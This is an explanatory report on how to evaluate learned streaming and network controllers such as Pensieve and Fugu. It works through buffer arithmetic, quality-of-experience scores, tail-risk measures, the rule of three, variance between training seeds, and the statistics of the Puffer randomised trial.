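# Evaluating learned control policies in deployed systems beyond average performance scores

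## How a learned controller works and how it is usually scored

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that makes repeated decisions inside a running system. Engineers have built learned controllers to pick the quality of the next few seconds of an online video, set how fast a computer sends data into a network, and choose which server handles a request. The older way of doing these jobs is to use a heuristic controller, which is a rule or planner that a person writes by hand. Researchers usually compare the two by running both under the same conditions and averaging a score, and learned controllers have often won on that measure. Operators who deploy a learned controller also need to know what happens in the small share of cases that go badly, and an average score is a poor guide to that.

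### The decision loop

At each step the controller receives a set of measurements, known as the state representation, and outputs one action. The system then changes, partly because of the action and partly for unrelated reasons, and a formula turns the result into a number, the reward. New measurements arrive and the loop starts again. (The research literature often says "policy" for the function that maps measurements to actions.)

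Reinforcement learning trains the function by running this loop a great many times and adjusting the network so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number at or slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. The $E$ stands for the expected value, so the training target is itself an average over all the ways a run could go.

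Recorded data alone cannot train a controller like this. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with prediction. A log of past downloads is enough to train a network to predict how long the next download will take, because the log records how long each one took. A network that makes decisions needs an environment that responds to them, because each decision changes the conditions for the next one. In practice, that environment is nearly always a simulator.

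### Chunks, buffer and stalls

Adaptive bitrate (ABR) streaming is the decision problem with the most public evidence. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks, typically 2 to 6 seconds long, and stores every chunk in several compressed versions. A version with a higher bitrate (more data per second of video) looks better but takes longer to download. Before each chunk, the ABR controller chooses which version to fetch.

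Downloaded video waits in the playback buffer. Playback drains the buffer by one second of video per second, while chunks arrive at a rate that depends on the network. If the buffer runs empty, the picture freezes until the next chunk has fully downloaded. This freeze is called a stall, or rebuffering.

Three equations describe the whole process, here in the form that Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSABR*, give them. Let $S$ be the size of the chosen chunk in megabits, $c$ the rate at which the network delivers it in megabits per second (Mbps), $b$ the seconds of video in the buffer when the download starts, $\Delta$ the length of a chunk and $B_{\max}$ the most the buffer can hold. The download time is

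$$d = S / c$$

the stall is whatever part of the download the buffer cannot cover,

$$T = \max(d - b,\ 0)$$

and the buffer at the next decision is

$$b_{\text{next}} = \min\{B_{\max},\ \max(b - d,\ 0) + \Delta\}.$$

The controller sets $S$ by choosing a version. It cannot control $c$ or observe it in advance, and its only information about $c$ is the speed of earlier downloads. The third equation shows why a bad choice can affect later chunks, because a large download leaves little video in the buffer and the next drop in network speed then causes a stall.

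### Pensieve

The learned ABR controller that later researchers have tested most often is Pensieve, from Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*. Its neural network takes six kinds of input:

- the network throughput measured during each of the last 8 chunk downloads
- the time each of those 8 downloads took
- the size of the next chunk in each of the 6 available versions
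- the current buffer level
- the number of chunks left in the video
- the bitrate of the last chunk

That makes 25 numbers, by the count in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026). *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) instead describes the same six kinds of input as a 6-by-8 array, with histories for the buffer level and the last bitrate as well. How much each input affects Pensieve's decisions is a separate question that matters later in this report.

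The controller outputs a probability for each of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). During training, the program draws the action at random according to those probabilities, so it tries a range of choices. Zangooei and colleagues note that the common practice in service is to take the action with the highest probability. The same 25 numbers then always give the same bitrate.

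Mao and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method, meaning that two networks learn side by side. One (the actor) chooses bitrates. The other (the critic) estimates how much reward normally follows from a given situation. The difference between what an action brought and what the critic expected is the advantage $A(s,a)$ of action $a$ in situation $s$, and training nudges the actor's parameters $\theta$ by

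$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t, a_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability that the actor gives to the action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. An action that did better than expected becomes more probable, and one that did worse becomes less so. An extra term, strong at first and weaker later, rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied. After training only the actor remains in use. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99, which lets a decision take account of roughly the next 100 steps, more than the 48 chunks of the test video.

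All of this happened in a simulator that applies the buffer arithmetic above to recorded network traces. It simulates 100 hours of video in 10 minutes, and a full training run took about 4 hours. The simulator is fast because it uses a simplified model of downloads, which computes download time from the chunk and the trace alone and assumes that every download uses all the recorded capacity.

### The score, and one decision worked through

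The reward in ABR research is a quality-of-experience (QoE) score. In its most common form, the score for one chunk is

$$q_t = R_t - 4.3\,T_t - |R_t - R_{t-1}|$$

with $R_t$ the bitrate of the chunk in Mbps, $T_t$ the stall in seconds and $R_{t-1}$ the bitrate of the chunk before. Higher quality earns points, while stalls and jumps in quality lose them. The weight of 4.3 equals the top bitrate in Mbps, so one second of frozen picture cancels exactly what one chunk of the best quality earns.

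Suppose the buffer holds 6 seconds of video, the network carries a steady 2 Mbps, the last chunk had a bitrate of 1,850 kbps, and each chunk lasts 4 seconds. Assume a chunk's size is exactly its bitrate times its length, although real encoders vary somewhat around this. The six choices then have the following results.

| Bitrate (kbps) | Download time (s) | Stall (s) | Score | Next buffer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
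| 300 | 0.6 | 0 | -1.25 | 9.4 |
| 750 | 1.5 | 0 | -0.35 | 8.5 |
| 1,200 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.55 | 7.6 |
| 1,850 | 3.7 | 0 | 1.85 | 6.3 |
| 2,850 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.85 | 4.3 |
| 4,300 | 8.6 | 2.6 | -9.33 | 4.0 |

At 4,300 kbps the chunk is 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to download. The buffer covers 6 seconds of that, and the viewer waits through the other 2.6. The score is 4.3 for quality, minus 11.18 for the stall, minus 2.45 for the jump in quality, or about -9.3. If the controller stays at 1,850 kbps, the download takes 3.7 seconds, and with no stall or change in quality the score is 1.85.

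The row for 2,850 kbps also scores 1.85, because the penalty for changing quality cancels the gain in quality. This holds for every upgrade that causes no stall, so an upgrade can raise the total score only through later chunks. Here it would not. With 4.3 seconds in the buffer, a second chunk at 2,850 kbps would stall for 1.4 seconds and score about -3.2, while dropping back to 1,850 would score 0.85. Training has to add up rewards over many steps because choosing 1,850 or 2,850 kbps now gives the same immediate reward but leaves a different amount of video in the buffer.

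Papers weight the score differently. Mao and colleagues used two further versions. One replaces the bitrate with its logarithm, on the assumption that viewers notice improvements less at high quality, and subtracts 2.66 per second of stall. The other gives a large bonus to high-definition bitrates and subtracts 8 per second of stall. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) kept the linear form but raised the stall weight to 10. With that weight, the 4,300 kbps decision above would score about -24 instead of -9.3. Average scores from two papers are therefore not comparable unless they use the same formula, even when both papers call the number QoE.

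### The hand-written rivals

Four heuristic controllers recur as the standard of comparison.

Buffer-based control chooses the bitrate from the buffer level, using two thresholds. *A Comparative Case Study of HTTP Adaptive Streaming Algorithms in Mobile Networks* (2017) describes a controller that picks the lowest quality below the lower threshold, the highest above the upper one, and follows any non-decreasing function of the buffer level in between. In the Pensieve experiments the thresholds were 5 and 15 seconds, so the 6-second buffer in the example would give a bitrate near the bottom of the range.

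BOLA also decides from the buffer level, but it derives its rule from an optimisation problem. For each version of a chunk, it takes a value that rises with quality and falls as the buffer fills, divides it by that version's size, and picks the version with the largest ratio. *BOLA* (2016) bounds how far the long-run average result can fall short of the best possible one, and this bound shrinks as a control parameter linked to the buffer size grows.

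Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts throughput, commonly as the harmonic mean of the last five measurements, and uses the forecast to compute the QoE score of every possible sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks. It fetches the next chunk at the first bitrate in the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the process.

Robust MPC plans in the same way but first lowers the forecast according to the largest forecasting error of the past five chunks. This correction made a large difference in the tests by Mao and colleagues. Plain MPC was sometimes too aggressive and did worse than a naive rule that matches the bitrate to the predicted throughput, while robust MPC came closest to Pensieve's performance.

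The argument for learning a controller is that such rules fit some conditions badly. Mao and colleagues give two examples. On a network that averaged about 4.5 Mbps but fluctuated heavily, robust MPC's cautious forecast stayed around 2 Mbps, and the player never reached the high bitrates although its buffer kept growing. In the other example, which used the score that favours high definition, robust MPC planned only five chunks ahead and chose medium quality. Pensieve fetched at 300 kbps until the buffer was large, then jumped to 1,850 kbps and held it for nearly 80 seconds. The second example is a reasonable illustration of what a learned controller can do beyond the reach of a short planner, though Mao and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations and did not claim that the gains in them were typical.

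### The usual test

Researchers have tested learned controllers in similar ways on two other network tasks that fit the same loop. In congestion control, the controller uses feedback such as delay, packet loss and delivery rate to decide how fast a sender should transmit. In load balancing, it decides which of several servers should receive each request, without directly seeing how busy each server is. For both tasks, as for video, Xia and colleagues define the score as an average over the steps of a run. The score is based on throughput, latency and loss in congestion control, and on delay alone in load balancing.

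For video, the test in the Pensieve paper is typical. Mao and colleagues assembled 2,000 traces of 320 seconds each, half from a US Federal Communications Commission broadband dataset and half from phones on buses, trains and other transport in Norway. They trained on a random 80% and tested on the rest, over 30 hours of recordings. A network emulator replayed each test trace while a real browser played the same 193-second video under each controller in turn. They divided each viewing's total score by its number of chunks and averaged the results over the traces. On the broadband traces, with the linear score above, Pensieve's average was 15.5% higher than robust MPC's. Across all networks and scores, they reported an improvement of 12% to 25% over the best existing controller.

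Two details of the set-up affect what that number covers. First, Mao and colleagues selected only traces whose original recordings had an average below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps. The upper limit removes connections on which the top bitrate is always right, and the lower one removes connections that cannot support any bitrate for long stretches. Both limits are sensible for separating good controllers from bad ones, but they exclude the worst networks from the average. Second, they ran only a small check outside the emulator, loading the test video ten times per controller on each of three real networks.

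The paper also plots the full spread of scores over the traces, but its abstract reports the average, and later work tried to improve on that average. The scores are averaged first over the chunks in each viewing session and then over sessions, so a session that froze for half a minute counts as one low value among several hundred.

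## What an average leaves out, and the measures that show it

In a hypothetical example, two video controllers, A and B, each play a 48-chunk video. Both receive the linear score from the Pensieve experiments, which subtracts 4.3 points per second of stall. Neither changes quality during a session, so the penalty for quality changes doesn't apply.

Controller A streams everything at 2.0 Mbps and never stalls, so every session scores 48 × 2.0 = 96. Controller B streams at 2.1 Mbps. In 99% of its sessions nothing goes wrong and the score is 100.8. In the other 1% the picture freezes for 60 seconds, which costs 4.3 × 60 = 258 points and leaves a score of about -157. B's average is

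$$0.99 \times 100.8 + 0.01 \times (-157.2) \approx 98.2$$

so B wins by 2.2 points. Its slightly higher bitrate adds 4.8 points to the average, and the minute-long freezes take away only 2.6.

The result depends on the stall weight. With a weight of $w$ points per second, B averages $100.8 - 0.6w$, which is below 96 only when $w$ exceeds 8. With the weight of 10 that Xia and colleagues chose, B would average 94.8 and lose, although its viewers would have the same experience.

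Which policy has the higher average also depends on luck. A test of 100 sessions has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of containing no frozen session, in which case B beats A in every session. There is another 37% chance of exactly one frozen session, and B still has the higher average. In the remaining 26% of tests, at least two sessions freeze, B's average drops to 95.6 or lower, and A has the higher average.

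### Quantiles, CVaR and the severe-stall rate

A quantile is a cut-off point in the ranked results. The 5% quantile of the score is the smallest value that at least 5% of sessions score at or below. For A, every quantile is 96. For B, the 5% quantile is 100.8, because only 1% of sessions are bad and the cut-off falls among the good ones. B therefore beats A on this measure too, by more than on the mean. A quantile doesn't reflect how bad the sessions below the cut-off are, so B's 5% quantile would still be 100.8 if its stalls lasted an hour.

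Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a stated worst share. Among the worst 5% of B's sessions, one in five freezes for 60 seconds and the others do not freeze at all, so the CVaR of its stall time is 12 seconds. The same sessions have an average score of 49.2. For A the two figures are 0 seconds and 96, and A comes out well ahead. For $N$ sessions with stall times $R_i$, the calculation is

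$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \xi + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i \max(R_i - \xi,\ 0)$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.95 for the worst 5% and $\xi$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the stall times. For B, $\xi$ is 0, the average excess over it is 0.6 seconds, and dividing by 0.05 gives 12.

Xie and colleagues use this formula in training, but they also give the more familiar definition, the average of all outcomes at or beyond the quantile. For B, that definition wrongly gives the plain mean of 0.6 seconds, because the quantile is 0 seconds and every session stalls for at least that long, so the average includes them all. This error is likely with stall times because so many of them are exactly zero. For their test results, Xie and colleagues avoid it by sorting the sessions and averaging the worst 5% directly.

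CVaR is itself an average over the worst sessions, so it hides differences among them. If the worst share is five sessions, one 60-second freeze and four clean sessions count the same as five 12-second freezes. CVaR also rests on little data, since it uses only the worst share. Xie and colleagues had 79 test traces, so their worst 5% is about four traces.

The severe-stall rate is the share of sessions whose total stall time exceeds a limit. With the 10-second limit that Xie and colleagues use, A's rate is 0 and B's is 1%. This is the easiest of the measures to explain to someone who runs a service. Its weakness is that 11 seconds of stalling counts as much as 10 minutes, and a controller that stalls for 9 seconds in every session has a rate of 0.

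| Measure | A | B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 96 | 98.2 | How the losses fall across sessions |
| 5% quantile of the score | 96 | 100.8 | Everything beyond the cut |
| Mean score in the worst 5% | 96 | 49.2 | The other 95%, and differences within the worst 5% |
| Mean stall in the worst 5% | 0 s | 12 s | The same, and picture quality |
| Sessions with over 10 s of stall | 0% | 1% | The length of a stall on either side of the limit |

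### The case for the mean

One could object that the mean is the right measure if the score captures exactly what viewers gain and lose. Over a million sessions, B delivers about 2.2 million more points than A, and that total already includes the 10,000 frozen sessions. On this view, anyone who finds B unacceptable must think that 258 points is too small a penalty for a minute's freeze, and should raise the stall weight and keep using the average.

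Selecting on a tail measure alone can also lead to a poor choice. A controller C that streams at 1.1 Mbps and never stalls would score 52.8 in every session, which is higher than the 49.2 that B averages in its worst 5%. A team that selected on CVaR alone would therefore choose C over B, and would nearly halve the bitrate for everyone to spare 1% of sessions from stalls.

The argument is sound if the score measures harm, but there is little reason to think it does. A linear score subtracts the same amount for one 60-second freeze as for 60 one-second freezes spread over 60 people. Researchers also disagree on how heavily to weight stalls. Xie and colleagues use a weight of 40 rather than 4.3, but their penalty is lighter relative to video quality. Their top bitrate is 120 Mbps, so a second of stall cancels only a third of the score for a best-quality chunk, whereas in the Pensieve experiments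 it cancels all of it. They keep the average score and report tail stalls beside it because, they argue, maximising an expected value can hide rare, severe stalls. That seems sensible while nobody knows the right weight.

The objection is also about the true average, but a tester sees only the average of a sample. In 37% of 100-session tests, B's average includes none of the harm. Switching to a tail measure does not help in those tests, because B's CVaR and severe-stall rate look as good as A's in the same sample. The tester needs more sessions, or sessions under conditions likely to cause a failure.

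### Chunks, sessions and people

Evaluators who rely on the mean must also specify what they are averaging, because the choice can change which policy scores higher. Suppose that viewers of B's frozen sessions give up after 12 chunks. In 100 sessions, 99 are then full and one is short, with a score of 25.2 - 258 = -232.8. Dividing the total score by the total number of chunks gives B 2.05 points per chunk against 2.00 for A. Averaging within each session first, as Mao and colleagues did, makes the short session count as -19.4 and lowers B's mean to 1.89, below A's.

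The difference did not arise in their experiment, because every test played the same video to the end, but it does arise in deployed services, where viewers can leave early. Pooling all the chunks gives short sessions little weight, and some sessions are short because the video froze for a long time.

Averaging by person instead of by session can again change which policy ranks higher. Suppose the sessions are full-length again, and 1,000 people watch 10,000 of them through B. Of these people, 980 have good connections, watch about ten sessions each and never see a freeze. The other 20 have poor connections and watch five sessions each, all of which freeze. The severe-stall rate is still 1% of sessions, but the stalls affect 2% of people. Averaging each person's sessions first, and then averaging across people, gives B a score of 95.6, just below A's 96.

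The operator could not tell from any of these averages that the service never works for 20 of its customers. The overall failure rate of 1% combines a rate of 0% in one group with 100% in another, and the operator can see this only by splitting the results by type of connection.

The example also shows why many sessions can contain little evidence. B's 100 frozen sessions come from 20 connections, so they are closer to 20 independent observations than to 100. The same problem arises in a benchmark for simulated industrial robots, where each robot does several jobs in a run and every job starts from the state the last one left. Treating the jobs as independent would make the results look more certain than they are, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents the benchmark, recommends counting whole runs or modeling the dependence. It also warns that the standard correction for clustered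 data can be unreliable when there are few runs. For video, the chunks in a session share a buffer and a connection, so 48 chunks are not 48 independent trials.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent sessions and sees no severe stall. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

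$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, more than 95% of tests of this size would have had at least one failure.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths in their series of endoscopic operations. They state the rule for samples larger than 30.

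A hundred clean sessions therefore put the failure rate below about 3%, which is three times B's actual rate. Ruling out a failure rate of $p$ takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ clean sessions, rounded up, which is 299 for a rate of 1% and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) adopts this number as a stopping rule. If one session fails, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs over 50% more sessions to rule out the same rate.

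For the 193-second video in the Pensieve experiments, 30,000 sessions are about 1,600 hours of playback. The Pensieve simulator could simulate them in under three hours, but the result would bound the failure rate only in the simulator, on the traces it replays. Replaying a trace does not add a new network condition. Mao and colleagues held back about 400 traces for testing. If none had produced a severe stall, the test would have ruled out failure rates above roughly 0.75%, and only for networks like those recorded.

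The derivation assumes that every session has the same chance of failing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as the simple approach when failure times are not recorded. It also considers developers who have already adjusted their system to pass the test. Such adjustment can undo the guarantee. A controller that fails in 1% of sessions passes a 299-session test about 5% of the time. If a team tests 20 such versions on fresh sessions, intending to ship one that passes, it has about a 64% chance of finding one.

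A bound on the overall failure rate also doesn't bound the rate for each group. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can be applied to subgroups such as age bands, using each subgroup's own sample size. If 30,000 sessions ran without a failure and 300 of them used satellite links, the test rules out only failure rates above 1% for satellite viewers.

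The rule of three can mislead when its cautious upper bound is fed into a later decision, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns. Suppose a new controller has run 100 sessions without a 60-second freeze, and an old one has run 30,000. An engineer who treats $3/n$ as the expected freeze rate deducts 7.7 points per session from the new controller's score and 0.03 from the old one's, so the new controller could lose simply because it is new. The paper recommends starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything already known about the risk, then updating it with the test results. This is a better way to estimate a rate, although there may be little to base the distribution on when the network has just been trained. The rule of three remains useful for checking which freeze rates a test was large enough to exclude.

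### Why rare, large losses widen the interval

A 95% confidence interval for a mean is usually the sample mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the session scores. The standard deviation depends heavily on whether the losses come in many small pieces or a few large ones. The three versions of B below all average 98.2 and lose the same total time to stalls.

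| Sessions that freeze | Length of freeze | Standard deviation of the score | Sessions for an interval of ±2.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 s | 7.7 | 47 |
| 1% | 60 s | 25.7 | 514 |
| 0.1% | 600 s | 81.5 | 5,180 |

The last column is the number of sessions needed for the interval to become as narrow as the gap between A and B. Making the freezes ten times rarer and ten times longer raises that number about tenfold, because the variance depends on the square of each loss. A loss of size $L$ with probability $p$ adds $pL$ to the average loss but roughly $pL^2$ to the variance, so if $pL$ stays fixed, the variance grows in proportion to $L$. In each row, the required sample contains about five frozen sessions, which provide nearly all the information about the harm.

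A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, extreme values make up a large part of the total. Viewing data are heavy-tailed, which widens the intervals in trials on real viewers.

The formula also fails when the sample contains no stalls, because testers do not know $\sigma$ and estimate it from the sample. In a 100-session test of B without stalls, every score is 100.8, so the estimated $\sigma$ is zero. The interval then has no width and excludes the true mean of 98.2. Real scores vary for other reasons too, so a real interval would have some width, but it would not account for the stalls the sample missed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from emergency medicine to use exact binomial intervals because normal approximations can fail when an event is rare or has not yet occurred.

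The bootstrap estimates an interval for the average by repeatedly drawing random samples from the observed results, recalculating the average each time and measuring the spread of those averages. Because it draws only from observed results, the interval cannot account for failures that the test never recorded.

### Variation between training runs

So far B has been a single trained network. Training is also partly random, because the network starts from random weights and tries random actions. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and changing it produces a different network from the same code and data. Testing one network in more sessions gives a better estimate of how that network performs, but engineers have to repeat the training with different seeds to learn how the next one might turn out. This matters to any operator who retrains the controller from time to time.

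In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the TRPO algorithm, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The groups looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = -9.09, p = 0.0016). One split doesn't show how often this happens, but published comparisons commonly used five runs or fewer.

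*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separately measures how much performance fluctuates during training, how much it differs between training runs, and how much one finished controller varies from trial to trial. For each, it reports a spread (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and a CVaR (the average over the worst cases). The tests on simulated robots covered five algorithms, with 30 training runs per task and 30 trials of each finished controller. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but did relatively poorly on every measure of reliability after training. On Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. This is probably the most direct evidence that ranking by typical performance and ranking by reliability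 give different results, though it comes from games and simulated robots rather than a running service.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how reliable results are when they come from a small number of training runs. Researchers at the time typically reported 3 to 10. Agarwal and colleagues did 100 runs for each of five algorithms on a set of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see what a smaller study would have reported. It took about 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median score reliably. Two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, may rank in the opposite order to the published one. Some of the reported progress came from differences in scoring rules. The CURL results used the best score reached during training, and DER came out far above CURL when scored the same way.

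"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends bootstrap confidence intervals and a plot called a performance profile, which shows the share of runs that score above each level. It proposes replacing the mean or median with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest.

### Current recommendations

Recent work mostly accepts these points and puts numbers on them. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a check with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The benchmark's main results use ten. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual formula for the number of training runs per method,

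$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation between runs, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for 5% significance and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference). With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99.

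These formulas concern the average over runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the confidence interval, which describes how precisely the experiment has estimated the mean, from the standard deviation, which describes how much the runs differ. More runs shrink the interval but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged. The standard deviation is more relevant to an operator who trains and deploys a single network, because that network's performance could fall anywhere in the spread. Zero counts again need care. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the 95% interval for the probability of an event that occurs in none of 50 training runs still reaches 7.1%.

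Much of the recent advice on running trials of a finished controller comes from robotics. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that 10 trials estimate a success rate near one half only to within about 30 percentage points, and recommends at least 100 trials for claims about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also arrives at 100 trials, and notes that a robot evaluation with thousands of trials reports no confidence intervals. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per controller.

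Video services need more data because their failures are much rarer. By the same kind of calculation, a service needs about 4,700 independent sessions per controller to show that a change has cut the severe-stall rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Two methods can reduce the number of trials needed. Sequential tests let the evaluator check results during the trials and stop once they are clear, without raising the risk of a false conclusion. Graded scores record how well each trial went instead of only whether it passed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two for robots, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a graded test that established a gap in 18 trials, where pass-or-fail results needed 80. A streaming test could record how low the buffer fell in each session. That would help if severe stalls tend to follow a nearly empty buffer, but much less if they come from sudden network failures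 that affect full and empty buffers alike.

The advice on averages for comparing algorithms needs more caution when it is used to judge a service. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means for a learned network controller. This measure suits comparisons between algorithms because it stops a few unusual runs from deciding which one looks best. But if an operator applied it to controller B's sessions, it would discard every frozen session and return 100.8. The paper also plots performance profiles, which keep the bad results. A profile of B's sessions would show 1% of them at -157.

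## Randomised trials on real viewers

A randomised trial randomly assigns each arriving viewer one of several controllers and compares the outcomes. Viewers use their own networks, so nobody has to choose the test's network conditions in advance, and random assignment spreads the bad connections roughly evenly across the controllers. Rare failures are still hard to measure this way. In the trial with the fullest public record, the researchers could not tell after 13 years' worth of video whether Pensieve stalled less than a simple buffer rule.

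### The Puffer trial

Puffer is a free website that Yan and colleagues built at Stanford to stream six over-the-air television channels live. They recruited viewers through advertisements on Google and Reddit and paid some people to watch. Puffer randomly assigned a controller to each visit to the player, and viewers did not know which one they had. The controllers chose bitrates on the server, so the team could swap them without changing anything in the viewer's browser. Each video chunk lasted about 2 seconds and came in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kbps. The buffer held at most 15 seconds of video.

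The main analysis covers about eight months of 2019 and five controllers: buffer-based control, MPC, robust MPC, Pensieve, and the team's own design, Fugu. Changing the channel started a new stream under the same controller, so one visit could contain many streams. Of about 1.47 million streams, Yan and colleagues dropped some 830,000, nearly all because the viewer watched for less than 4 seconds. Dropping data after random assignment can bias a trial if one controller drives more people away in those first seconds. The dropped share was 56% or 57% for every controller, so the exclusions probably introduced little bias. The remaining 637,189 streams amount to 13.1 years of video, sent to 54,612 internet addresses.

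| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) | Average time on the player (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 | 33.6 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 | 30.8 |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 | 31.6 |
| Robust MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 | 31.0 |

Picture quality here is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how close the compressed picture is to the original. A higher SSIM is better, and so is a smaller change in SSIM between chunks.

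Fugu had the best and steadiest picture. Only robust MPC stalled less, and it had the worst picture in the trial. Pensieve had held a clear lead in emulation, but in the trial it stalled for 0.17% of the time against 0.19% for buffer-based control, and its picture was 0.30 dB worse.

Fugu's viewers also stayed 5% to 9% longer on average, but the whole difference came from the 4% of visits that lasted more than three hours. Below that length, the distributions of viewing time were nearly identical. The longer average may not mean that people preferred Fugu, since better everyday streaming would probably lengthen some of the shorter visits too. Yan and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the effect.

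### Why 13 years of video settled so little

Only 24,328 of the streams, or 4%, stalled. They froze for a total of 7.9 days, an average of about 28 seconds each. Each controller had roughly 4,900 stalled streams, so if they had all frozen for the same length of time, chance would move a controller's total stall time by only about 3% in either direction.

Yan and colleagues calculated much wider 95% intervals, between ±13% and ±21% of the stall ratio (time stalled divided by time watched). About 90 to 230 stalls of equal length would give intervals that wide. The data are much less informative than their number suggests because stall times and viewing times are both heavy-tailed.

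Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they come from a bootstrap that treats streams as independent even though the trial had about 12 streams per internet address.

The results do not show whether Pensieve or buffer-based control stalls less. With the narrower margin of ±13%, Pensieve's stall ratio lies between about 0.15% and 0.19% and buffer-based control's between about 0.17% and 0.21%, so Pensieve could be clearly better or slightly worse.

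Most of the information about stalls came from a small part of the audience. Connections that averaged under 6 Mbps made up 14% of viewing time and 83% of stalls. If the 83% is a share of stall time, people on slow connections spent about 1% of their viewing time waiting, and everyone else about 0.03%. The five controllers together played 1.8 years of video on slow connections, or about 0.36 years each. Another year of viewing on fast connections would have added very little. (The original Pensieve tests used only traces that averaged under 6 Mbps, so they resemble this slow group more than they resemble Puffer's audience as a whole.)

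Yan and colleagues say that a 20% improvement in the stall ratio is too small to detect with one year of video per controller, and they calculate that telling apart two controllers that truly differ by 15% takes about 2 years of video. If that means 2 years for each controller, the two figures agree. The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so 15% with 2 years of video corresponds to 15% times $\sqrt{2}$, or about 21%, with one year.

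Both figures look a little optimistic given the trial's own intervals. When each of two ratios is uncertain by ±13%, the difference between them is uncertain by about $\sqrt{13^2 + 13^2} \approx 18\%$. Even that precision required at least 2.5 years of video per controller. Earlier papers had claimed gains of between 3% and 25% based on replayed traces or live tests lasting hours or days.

These limits apply to a study the size of Puffer, which averaged about 60 streams at a time. Yan and colleagues understood YouTube to average over 60 million. At that rate, viewers would watch 13.1 years of video in about seven seconds. Yan and colleagues suggest that chance may matter less at that scale and systematic error may matter more.

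### How Fugu divides the work

Fugu uses machine learning only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. A neural network receives the sizes and download times of the last 8 chunks, some statistics from the server's network connection, and the size of the proposed chunk. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under 0.25 seconds to over 9.75 seconds.

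A conventional MPC planner makes the decision. It looks five chunks ahead, or about 10 seconds, and scores each chunk as

$$Q - |Q - Q_{\text{prev}}| - 100\,T$$

where $Q$ is the chunk's SSIM in decibels, $Q_{\text{prev}}$ is that of the chunk before, and $T$ is the stall in seconds. Because $T$ is uncertain, the planner averages the score over the predicted download times.

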